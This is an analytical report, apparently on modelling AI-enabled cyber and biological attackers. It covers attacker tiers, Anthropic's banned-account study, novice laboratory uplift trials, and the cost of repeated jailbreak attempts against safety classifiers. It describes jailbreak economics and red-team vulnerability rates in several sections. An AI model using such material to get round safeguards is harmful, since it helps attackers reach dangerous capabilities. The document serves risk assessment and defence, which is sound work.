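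The task force warned that it can be hard to tell which tier an attacker belongs to. Strong attackers use the simplest method that works, partly to hide among the many weaker attackers, so a simple attack is weak evidence that the attacker belongs to a low tier. States may also lend advanced tools to outside groups.

The NCSC uses broader classes, and it has updated its view of them as AI has improved. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, distinguished three groups by intent, skill and resources. The top group was the most capable states. The middle group included other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised criminals. The bottom group was novices, such as opportunistic criminals and political hackers. The NCSC expected AI to help novices most with phishing, though from a low base. It expected AI not to help them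 with lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads from one machine to others on the same network. It also saw a realistic possibility that expertise and money would matter less as better models spread.

The NCSC's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), again ranked a few states above all other attackers. The NCSC expected only these states to have the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models. Skilled criminals would probably find ways round the safeguards on available models and sell the resulting tools as a service, giving novices abilities they could not have developed themselves. The NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027.

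The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* followed in November 2026 with an assessment that looks ahead to 2028. The agency's recent warnings have focused on volume. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne attributes the danger to old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit in enormous numbers. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

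If Horne is right, AI undermines the American scheme more directly than RAND's. The boundary between Tiers II and III depends on the ability to discover new vulnerabilities, and analysts can infer less about an attacker from that ability once a model can supply it. RAND's tiers also include money, staff and infrastructure, which a model does not automatically provide.

### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

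For direct evidence on whether skill still matters, analysts can look at what attackers ask AI models to do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 actions. They then gave each account a risk score out of 100:

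| Component | Maximum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the actor, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | The model's ability to enable the requested harm, and the risk of the interface used |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Claude graded each actor's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Guru and colleagues assessed impact by combining scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with the judgement of Anthropic's investigators.

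The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers asked for help with phishing less often and with exploring a network after a break-in more often. Guru and colleagues report that more low- and mid-skill actors were using Claude in live operations, which suggests that novices may have progressed further than the NCSC expected in 2024. But lateral movement remained rare, and 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for it.

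Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The scoring method may also explain part of it, because an account earns points for the model's ability to enable the harm the account requests. Anthropic's models improved during the year, so the same request could have scored higher in 2026 than in 2025.

Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score and compared skill with the rest. The correlation was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The actor behind a state-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors.

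Guru and colleagues also point out that removing skill barely changed the ranking of the accounts and left the top six in the same order. This adds little, because skill is one of four ingredients in a component worth 35 points and removing it was unlikely to change the ranking much.

The weak correlation may have causes other than a decline in the importance of skill. Claude's grades may be inaccurate, and random errors in them would weaken the correlation. If half the variation in the grades were noise, for example, the true correlation would be about 0.40. Strong attackers may also have looked less skilled than they were because they asked Claude only for routine help, as the Defense Science Board's warning about simple methods would suggest.

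The study includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught, so it may leave out the most skilled ones. In a commentary on the study, the law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly said that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. If attackers who combine great skill with high risk are the best at avoiding detection, their absence would make skill look less important than it is.

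Guru and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that skill poorly predicts how much uplift an attacker gets from AI. But the score includes no baseline estimate of what these attackers could have done without Claude, so an expert who uses Claude to save an afternoon's work might score highly while gaining little. Anthropic also selected the accounts, designed the score and supplied the model that graded skill. It anonymised the data, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the grades.

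The study is still valuable because few outsiders can observe hundreds of real attackers using a leading model. It is good evidence that apparent skill is a poor way for Anthropic to prioritize the attackers it detects, but much weaker evidence that skill no longer matters among attackers in general.

### What separates attackers now?

Guru and colleagues think orchestration now separates dangerous attackers from the rest. Orchestration is the ability to build software around a model so that it carries out many stages of an attack by itself. The idea is plausible, but their main evidence is the November 2025 campaign, and one case is not enough to show it. Building such software also takes skill, at least until somebody sells a version that novices can use.

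Attackers were buying skill this way long before language models. The Defense Science Board reported in 2013 that ready-made attack kits cost between $40 and $4,000 and let almost anyone exploit known, unpatched vulnerabilities. Unlike those kits, which could do only what their makers had planned, a language model can write new code for a specific target. Attackers can also substitute money for skill when attacking AI safeguards. FAR.AI's toolkit found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58, which is well within an OC1 budget.

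Skill is therefore becoming a poor way to separate attackers in the lower tiers, where money and automation probably distinguish them better. Skill remains more useful at the top, because a model subscription doesn't provide recruited spies, tampered equipment or expertise years ahead of public knowledge. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC still judged that the most advanced uses of AI were limited to a few states. Money alone is a poor way to rank these attackers, because states have already paid for many of their tools.

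For repeated-sampling attacks, developers would do better to assess money, automation and skill separately than to use a single tier. Money and automation largely determine how many attempts an attacker can make, while skill affects how much the attacker gains from them. A novice with $30,000 and an expert with $1,000 might both be placed in OC2 as the nearest fit. The novice could afford thirty times as many attempts, but the expert would be much more likely to know which answer was right.

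## How do biosecurity analysts rank attackers?

Biosecurity analysts also rank attackers from lone amateurs to states, but they give more weight to skill and motive, and less to money, than cyber analysts do. Very few people want to start an epidemic. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating the risks of advanced AI, credits the writer Holden Karnofsky with the idea that the people able to make a biological weapon and the people who want one hardly overlap. Terrorists also have easier options. The attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people without biological weapons, cost al-Qaeda about $900,000, adjusted for inflation, according to Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025).

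Hands-on skill matters more in biology because the attacker has to make something physical. Copied software runs the same way for everyone, but a laboratory procedure that works for one person can fail for another.

Budget is also a weaker guide to the worst outcome when the pathogen is contagious. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the number of victims depends largely on how much an attacker can produce and disperse, which costs money. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so a small release could in principle kill as many people as a large one. Righetti's model of attacks by individuals therefore uses the same figures for every attacker: a 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and about 2.5 million deaths (range 100,000 to 10 million) if it does.

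Analysts have much less evidence for ranking biological attackers than cyber attackers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the risk of AI misuse in both fields by the same method in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For cyber attacks, they could use breach reports, catalogues of vulnerabilities and tests on simulated networks. The modern record contains effectively no successful sophisticated biological attacks, so experts have to guess how an imagined attacker would fare, and nobody can check their guesses against real outcomes.

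### From lone novice to state programme

Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, divides potential biological attackers into five ranks:

| Rank | People | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1 to 5, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic home set-up | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1 to 5, with relevant PhDs | Possibly a university laboratory | $10,000 to $1 million |
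| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million to $100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs, plausibly with state links | Purpose-built | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable group | World-class team, probably with state links | State of the art | $100 million to $10 billion |

The two lowest ranks have the same budget and differ only in training and facilities. Even the minimum of $10,000 would pay for more than 1.5 million refusals from Claude Fable 5.2 at the prices given earlier, so money barely separates these attackers in a repeated-sampling attack. The budgets of the three groups also overlap, and a group's rank depends more on its staff and buildings than on its money.

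Anterola and colleagues use a simpler scheme with four ranks: novices with a basic science background, semi-skilled people with roughly a master's degree, expert teams with PhDs and laboratory access, and state programmes. A lone expert has no obvious place in it. The same label can also mean different things in different schemes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a "moderately capable group" as hundreds of researchers, while Righetti uses the term for anything above a few tens of PhDs. Two developers could therefore both claim to have tested against moderately capable groups but mean teams of very different sizes.

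James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes avoiding this problem by grading each attacker separately on six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The grades would guide test design. For example, Zhang asks whether allowing a model five tries at a task or a hundred better matches a given attacker's time and money.

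### Three historical attackers

Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001 and infected 17 others. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an American army laboratory, acted alone in sending them, but he died in 2008 before any trial. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to spread biological agents in the early 1990s and later turned to the nerve gas sarin, which it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Soviet Union secretly ran the largest known biological weapons programme for decades, violating the Biological Weapons Convention after 1975.

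| | Anthrax letters | Aum Shinrikyo | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest rank | Highly skilled individual | Somewhat capable group | Highly capable group |
| People | Probably one | A small scientific team inside a large cult | Tens of thousands |
| Money | Little beyond the use of an employer's laboratory | About $60 million on all weapons of mass destruction | About $35 billion |
| Time | Probably days to months | About five years | Decades |
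| Result | 5 deaths | No known deaths from biological agents; at least 13 from sarin in Tokyo | A large arsenal with no confirmed use in war; an accidental anthrax leak in 1979 killed more than 60 |

Righetti supplies the spending figures for Aum and the Soviet Union. Aum's spending was comparable to that of some states, such as South Africa (an estimated $30 million) and Iraq (an estimated $80 million). The comparison is rough because Aum's total includes chemical weapons.

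In these cases, rank does not reliably predict the number of deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that the person behind the letters had access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. That person did more harm with biological agents than a cult with $60 million. The Soviet deaths resulted from an accident, and the state decided not to attack, so the death toll does not show how much harm the programme could have done.

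The letters also show why some analysts treat insiders as a separate class. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that insiders can bypass identity checks, authorisation and monitoring, which makes a model's own safeguards less effective against them. Ivins, if guilty, already had the training, the equipment and a legitimate reason to be in the laboratory.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that with AI assistance, groups like Aum could achieve far more devastating results. That follows if Aum failed mainly because it lacked information, but better instructions might have helped much less if it lacked practised staff and good judgement.

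### More attackers or worse attacks

AI can increase biological risk by enabling more people to cause harm or by helping those who already can to cause more. General chatbots mostly increase the number of people who can cause harm, because they gather scattered knowledge and explain it step by step. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that creating dangerous new organisms would require biological design tools, which are AI models that work on genetic sequences and protein structures. The two kinds of system are starting to merge as chatbots learn to operate these tools.

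Righetti has tried to estimate the growth in the number of people capable of making a virus. The model covers "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. For each level of education, it combines the number of people with the shares who could make a virus, who would escape detection and who would try in a given year.

Righetti assumes that, without new AI help, 20% of people with PhDs in laboratory biology could make a virus, compared with 1% of people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) and 0.1% of others. In the main AI scenario, people receive AI coaching in both laboratory work and planning, and these shares rise to 40%, 11% and 1%. The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000.

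The estimated chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05% a year. Righetti expects the newly capable people to be less likely to attack. In this scenario, about 0.3 per million capable biology PhDs would try each year, compared with 0.06 per million capable STEM graduates. If these guesses about intent are right, counting capable people overstates the growth in risk.

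The guesses are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% interval for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to nearly 13% a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the estimates. Their median was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. They put their own figures into the same model, so their rough agreement supports the estimates more than it supports the model's structure.

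Righetti's main estimate excludes any increase in harm from people who could already carry out an attack. In a further scenario, AI also helps lone attackers identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic, and expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. The model excludes states and large groups, so Righetti suggests treating the results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI.

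*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that states will gain less from AI in relative terms because they can already do a great deal. But even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories. In a hypothetical example, AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.05% and a state's from 50% to 60%. The novice's chance grows fivefold and the state's by only a fifth, but the state gains 10 percentage points while the novice gains 0.04.

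### Does unwritten skill keep novices out?

People who doubt that AI will produce many new bioterrorists often point to tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement gained through practice and hard to write down. On this view, a model can supply instructions but cannot give someone manual skill or teach them to see why an experiment has failed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, adds in *Bio hazards* (2026), a magazine article on AI and bioterrorism, that users who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. Buying more attempts would not solve this, because every successful jailbreak gives the novice another answer to check.

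Anterola and colleagues express the argument mathematically. An attack consists of several stages, and all of them must succeed:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each *p* is the chance of completing one stage, given success in the earlier ones. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of getting through the planning stage and a 0.1% chance of getting through the remaining stages. Perfect advice on planning can at most double the overall chance, from 0.05% to 0.1%. As long as the physical stages remain hard, a model that helps only with information has a limited effect.

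Anterola and colleagues give two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Some stages offer alternative routes, and an attacker needs only one to work. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%, so an estimate based on a single route is too low. Laboratory automation and biological design tools may also turn physical problems into information problems, which AI can help solve.

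In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an article from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models know about biology, Jia, Bostock and Mak object that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks alone. By their estimate, learning to carry out a whole procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. But they argue that the simplest route to harm requires only the basic skills.

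As part of their evidence, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year who enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. Most of these people had teachers, proper equipment and no reason to hide. Their success is good evidence that ordinary people can learn the basic skills, but weaker evidence that a secretive individual would do so alone.

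AI models may now supply some of the expert judgement. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models it had tested scored almost 90% higher than PhD-level experts on questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In a harder test, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records available at 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the criteria.

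The two results are compatible. A troubleshooting question describes what has gone wrong, while the agents in *LabBench* had to find what mattered among many records. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. A novice may be unable to give such hints. However, Reilly and colleagues based their criteria on the laboratory's actual decisions, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

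### Trials on paper and on screen

Direct evidence comes from experiments that compare novices with AI models to novices with only the internet. Early results were reassuring. Anterola and colleagues recount that RAND found in 2024 that the models of the time made no statistically significant difference to the viability of people's attack plans.

Later models have helped novices much more with written work. In the UK AI Security Institute's virus-recovery study, described earlier, models multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Graders marked protocols out of ten, and a score below five meant at least one essential component was missing. The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025.

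An odds ratio of 4.7 means that the odds of success, not the probability, were 4.7 times as high for novices with models as for the internet group. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the ratio would imply 34% for the group with models. If 50% had, it would imply 82%.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Calvin Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from the first half of 2025. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with an expert baseline.

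The models often did better without the novices. On SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting, leading experts scored 22% on average and novices with models scored 28%, according to *Bio hazards*. The latest models as of May 2026, the date of the article, scored between 55% and 61% by themselves. Novices evidently didn't make full use of the models, although the gap is also partly due to the newer models being more capable.

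### The Active Site laboratory trial

Good answers from an AI model matter only if novices can use them in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this, a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The few previous studies of hands-on work were short or had ten participants or fewer.

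The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to complete tasks that together resemble producing a virus, and the virus they worked with was harmless. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

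The models were from mid-2025: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and several OpenAI models including o3. GPT-5 was added about two weeks before the trial ended. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what novices might gain after getting past that safeguard.

The main result showed no significant difference between the groups. Four participants with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have seriously hindered participants or helped them considerably.

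Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a moderate effect, a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The difference was clearest in growing human cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without. A one-sided test gave P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance. This is weaker evidence than the same value from a two-sided test. Participants with models also got further in 21 of 22 monitored steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

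The trial's results give some support to both sides of the argument about unwritten skill. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, without a teacher or a model, although Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard to learn without a mentor. But more than nine in ten participants in each group failed to complete the core sequence. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, all of which the trial left out.

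### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Hong and colleagues noted that the models often supplied incorrect genetic sequences. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published a closer analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, in November 2026. SecureBio and RAND researchers read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

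By the original count, 56 of the 60 participants in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) by the original count.

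Poor planning thus accounts for 31 of the 48 failures among people who requested materials. This weakens the case that manual skill was the main obstacle in this task, but does not refute it. The 29 who planned correctly may have been more capable than the rest, and some of those who planned poorly might have failed in the lab even with the right plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find greater uplift. *Bio hazards* reported in May 2026 that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later that year.

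It is also unclear whether using a model more helps. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. Neither comparison settles the question because participants chose how much to use the models, and persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

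### Who gains most from a model?

Most of this research studies complete novices, who may not be the attackers with the most to gain. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which proposes a way to test whether models help people make weapons of mass destruction, excludes people with no technical training because it argues they could not act on a model's guidance. It also excludes people with medium or high skill, arguing that they could already plan or carry out an attack, so including them would exaggerate the model's contribution.

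The argument about skilled people is weak, because a control group of equally skilled people without the model would show how much they could do unaided. Leaving out people of medium skill is particularly risky, because they can do much of the practical work and recognise some bad advice but still lack knowledge that a model might supply. *Bio hazards* reports that many researchers, including Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, are especially worried about people with some expertise.

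Evidence on trained people is sparse and mixed. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own trials, protocols written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it, rising to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be noise.

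*Bio hazards* reports that Anthropic also found its Opus and Mythos models helped PhD-level experts write better protocols more quickly, but every protocol still contained errors that would have made it fail in practice. Experts may be able to find and correct such errors over repeated experiments, but a test of written protocols does not measure that ability.

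## How much more can a rich attacker achieve than a poor one?

An attacker can spend money on staff, equipment and expertise, but the simplest way to use it against a safeguard is to buy attempts. Suppose three attackers with $10, $1,000 and $100,000 each want one answer that a model normally refuses to give. If each attempt costs 10 cents and nobody bans their accounts, they can make 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 attempts. A short refusal from Claude Fable 5.2 costs only 0.6 cents, so 10 cents leaves room for a model that reasons at length and for a second model that sorts answers from refusals.

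### Three budgets against two safeguards

The weak safeguard follows the formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their 2024 data, −log(ASR) = a × N^(−b), with a = 3.2, b = 0.28 and natural logarithms. The curve is only an illustration because these values come from just two of their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after 100 and 10,000 attempts. It gives 62% after 1,000 attempts, where they measured 63%. The strong safeguard is hypothetical and gives every attempt on every request a one-in-a-million chance of success.

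| Budget | Attempts | Success against the weak safeguard | Success against the strong safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | 41% | 0.01% |
| $1,000 | 10,000 | 78% | 1% |
| $100,000 | 1,000,000 | 93% (extrapolated) | 63% |

An attacker with 10,000 times as much money has little more than twice the chance of success against the weak safeguard, but about 6,300 times the chance against the strong one. The difference between tiers is therefore much larger when safeguards are strong. When they are weak, the difference is small because even a poor attacker can achieve a large share of what a rich one can.

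The 93% figure is extrapolated to a hundred times as many attempts as Hughes and colleagues made, and Biroli's results suggest that such extrapolations can be unreliable. But the true figure must be between 78% and 100%, so the rich attacker's advantage is small in any case.

The average cost of one success against the strong safeguard is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success, or $0.10 ÷ 0.000001 = $100,000. An attacker's chance of success is roughly proportional to their budget when they have far less than this, while an attacker with far more is almost sure to succeed and gains almost nothing from extra money. If the safeguard failed once in a thousand attempts, a success would cost $100 on average, and the safeguard would usually stop only the $10 attacker, who would have about a 10% chance. If it failed once in a trillion attempts, even $100,000 would buy only a one-in-a-million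 chance, so all three attackers would almost certainly fail and would be nearly equal again.

One failure in a million is somewhat better than the rates that red teams have measured on real classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks by paid testers on several versions of Anthropic's classifiers. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to an older system, or about 19 per million. They found about 9 per million in each of two newer designs (2 in 226,000 queries and 5 in 569,000). In more than 1,700 hours of testing on a further version, nobody found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's.

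If 9 per million were the chance of success per attempt, the three attackers would succeed about 0.1%, 9% and more than 99.9% of the time. But the testers were people who could learn from each reply, so a script that varies requests at random might do much worse. Each of the testers' successes also unlocked several answers, which is worth more than the single answer in the comparison. Skilled people with better tools can do better still. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for one of the newer designs.

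Published success rates usually don't show how much each success cost. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that the standard rate counts a success equally whether it took one query or the whole budget, and proposes a score that shrinks with each extra step. That score suits an attacker for whom each step is expensive, but it would understate the danger from an attacker with $100,000, who would hardly notice the cost of a few hundred more steps. A curve of success against spending works for both, because readers can look up the budget that concerns them.

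Money also gives a bigger advantage when a plan needs several answers. Suppose an attack requires ten answers, the attacker can spend the full budget on each, and the chances of getting each one are independent. Against the weak safeguard, the poorest attacker would get all ten about 0.01% of the time, the middle one 8% and the richest about 50%. Even a weak safeguard can therefore separate attackers with different budgets if the plan is long enough. This no longer holds if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak or can get the missing answers from a textbook.

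### Many poor attackers or a few rich ones

A rich attacker is more dangerous than a poor one, but there are far more poor ones. To compare the tiers, a developer can estimate each tier's expected harm per year and add them up:

H = Σ (n × q × s × c × D)

For each tier, *n* is the number of actors, *q* is the chance that one of them tries in a given year, *s* is the chance of getting past the safeguards, *c* is the chance of then completing the attack, and *D* is the damage if the attack succeeds.

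In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind, ranging from phishing by OC1 actors to espionage by OC5 actors. They estimated risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches per year, the chance of success and the economic damage. They assumed that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, which means setting *s* to 1. The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. These systems did not consistently help low-tier attackers more than high-tier ones, or the reverse, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

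These results are tentative, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. A language model stood in for them in the others. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, and there the humans expected a much larger increase in risk than the model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This disagreement is a serious problem because the number of attackers largely determines whether the poor ones matter most.

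The following figures are invented, apart from the chances of getting past the safeguards, which come from the budget comparison above.

| | Poor attackers | Middle tier | Rich attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Number of actors | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of trying in a year | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of carrying the attack through | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Damage per attack | $5,000 | $50,000 | $1 million |
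| Expected harm with weak safeguards | $4.1 million | $1.6 million | $0.7 million |
| Expected harm with strong safeguards | $1,000 | $20,000 | $500,000 |

With weak safeguards, poor attackers cause almost two thirds of the harm. Each rich attacker is about 1,800 times as harmful as a poor one, but there are 10,000 poor attackers for every rich one. Strong safeguards remove nearly all the harm from poor attackers but only about a third of the harm from rich ones. Total harm falls by about 92%, and rich attackers cause 96% of what remains.

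Whether rich or poor attackers cause more harm also depends on how damage grows with resources. If each rich attacker could do $1 billion of damage instead of $1 million, rich attackers would cause more than 99% of the harm with either safeguard, and replacing the weak safeguard with the strong one would reduce total harm by only about a third. For a contagious pathogen, damage may be about the same whoever releases it, as Righetti's model assumes. Poor attackers could then cause most of the harm if enough of them were able to carry out the attack, but the trials with novices have not settled whether enough could.

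Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the factors may be related. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused requests more reliably when the harm would be difficult to carry out than when it would be easy. Difficulty here covers expertise, equipment, time, money and legal obstacles. On one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, requests rated 3 out of 5 for severity succeeded 34% of the time at the lowest difficulty rating and never at the highest. A language model assigned the ratings, and people checked a sample of the difficulty ratings, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

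If the pattern holds more widely, *s* tends to be high where *c* is high. Easy attacks, which are the ones poor actors can manage, would then contribute more harm than one would estimate from separate averages of *s* and *c*. Being strict about costly threats still has some value, because a well-funded group may be able to carry out a threat that is too costly for an individual.

### Recognising a good answer

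More attempts produce more good answers, but the attacker still has to find them. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B answer mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. With 100 answers per problem, at least one was right for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 the figure was 98.4%. They then used automatic methods to pick a single final answer, either the most common one or the one that a scoring model rated highest. With these methods, the largest improvement from the same hundredfold increase in answers was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems solved correctly.

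On programming problems, software can test each answer and discard those that fail. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of real software repair tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The model is old, but checks that accept wrong answers are still a problem. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is right, and that a check passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Among 10,000 answers, it passes 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so only about one in six accepted answers is right. Generating ten times as many answers gives the attacker ten times as many right ones but doesn't change that proportion.

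Using more AI judges may not improve the check much. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that adding judges can make the group more likely to accept wrong answers if the judges share blind spots. Wrong answers from stronger models also pass a fixed check more often. An attacker who uses the same model to write and assess an answer faces both problems.

A cyber attacker can often test an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, by running it against a copy of the target program. A script can do this thousands of times, and even a novice can tell whether the exploit worked. Some parts of an attack can't be tested this way. A copy of the program will not show whether an employee will believe a phishing email, and a failed attempt on a live network may alert its defenders.

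Checking biological advice takes experience or laboratory work, so repeated sampling helps a team of trained biologists more than a novice. Money can narrow this gap by paying for staff and equipment, but anyone the attacker hires might report the plan. In cyber attacks, the same number of attempts can help attackers with a wider range of skill levels.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, AISI) tested six models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. Letting the models submit new answers repeatedly raised success by 25.2 percentage points when software told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Even the 9.3-point gain reflects generous scoring, because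 a question counted as solved if any submission was right, whether or not the model knew which one.

They also used HealthBench, which tests medical conversations against marking schemes written by physicians. Raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million improved the average score by only 0.3 points. But when they divided the budget among ten separate attempts, the share of cases with at least one above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. Finding those better answers took a grader with the physicians' marking scheme. The models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

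However, feedback made no significant difference to success on HealthBench or on two other benchmarks. HealthBench's medical conversations are also only a rough stand-in for laboratory protocols. The results support the general point in AISI's *More compute, more capability* that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, but they do not show how much sampling would help a biological attacker.

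### Cyber success against computing budget

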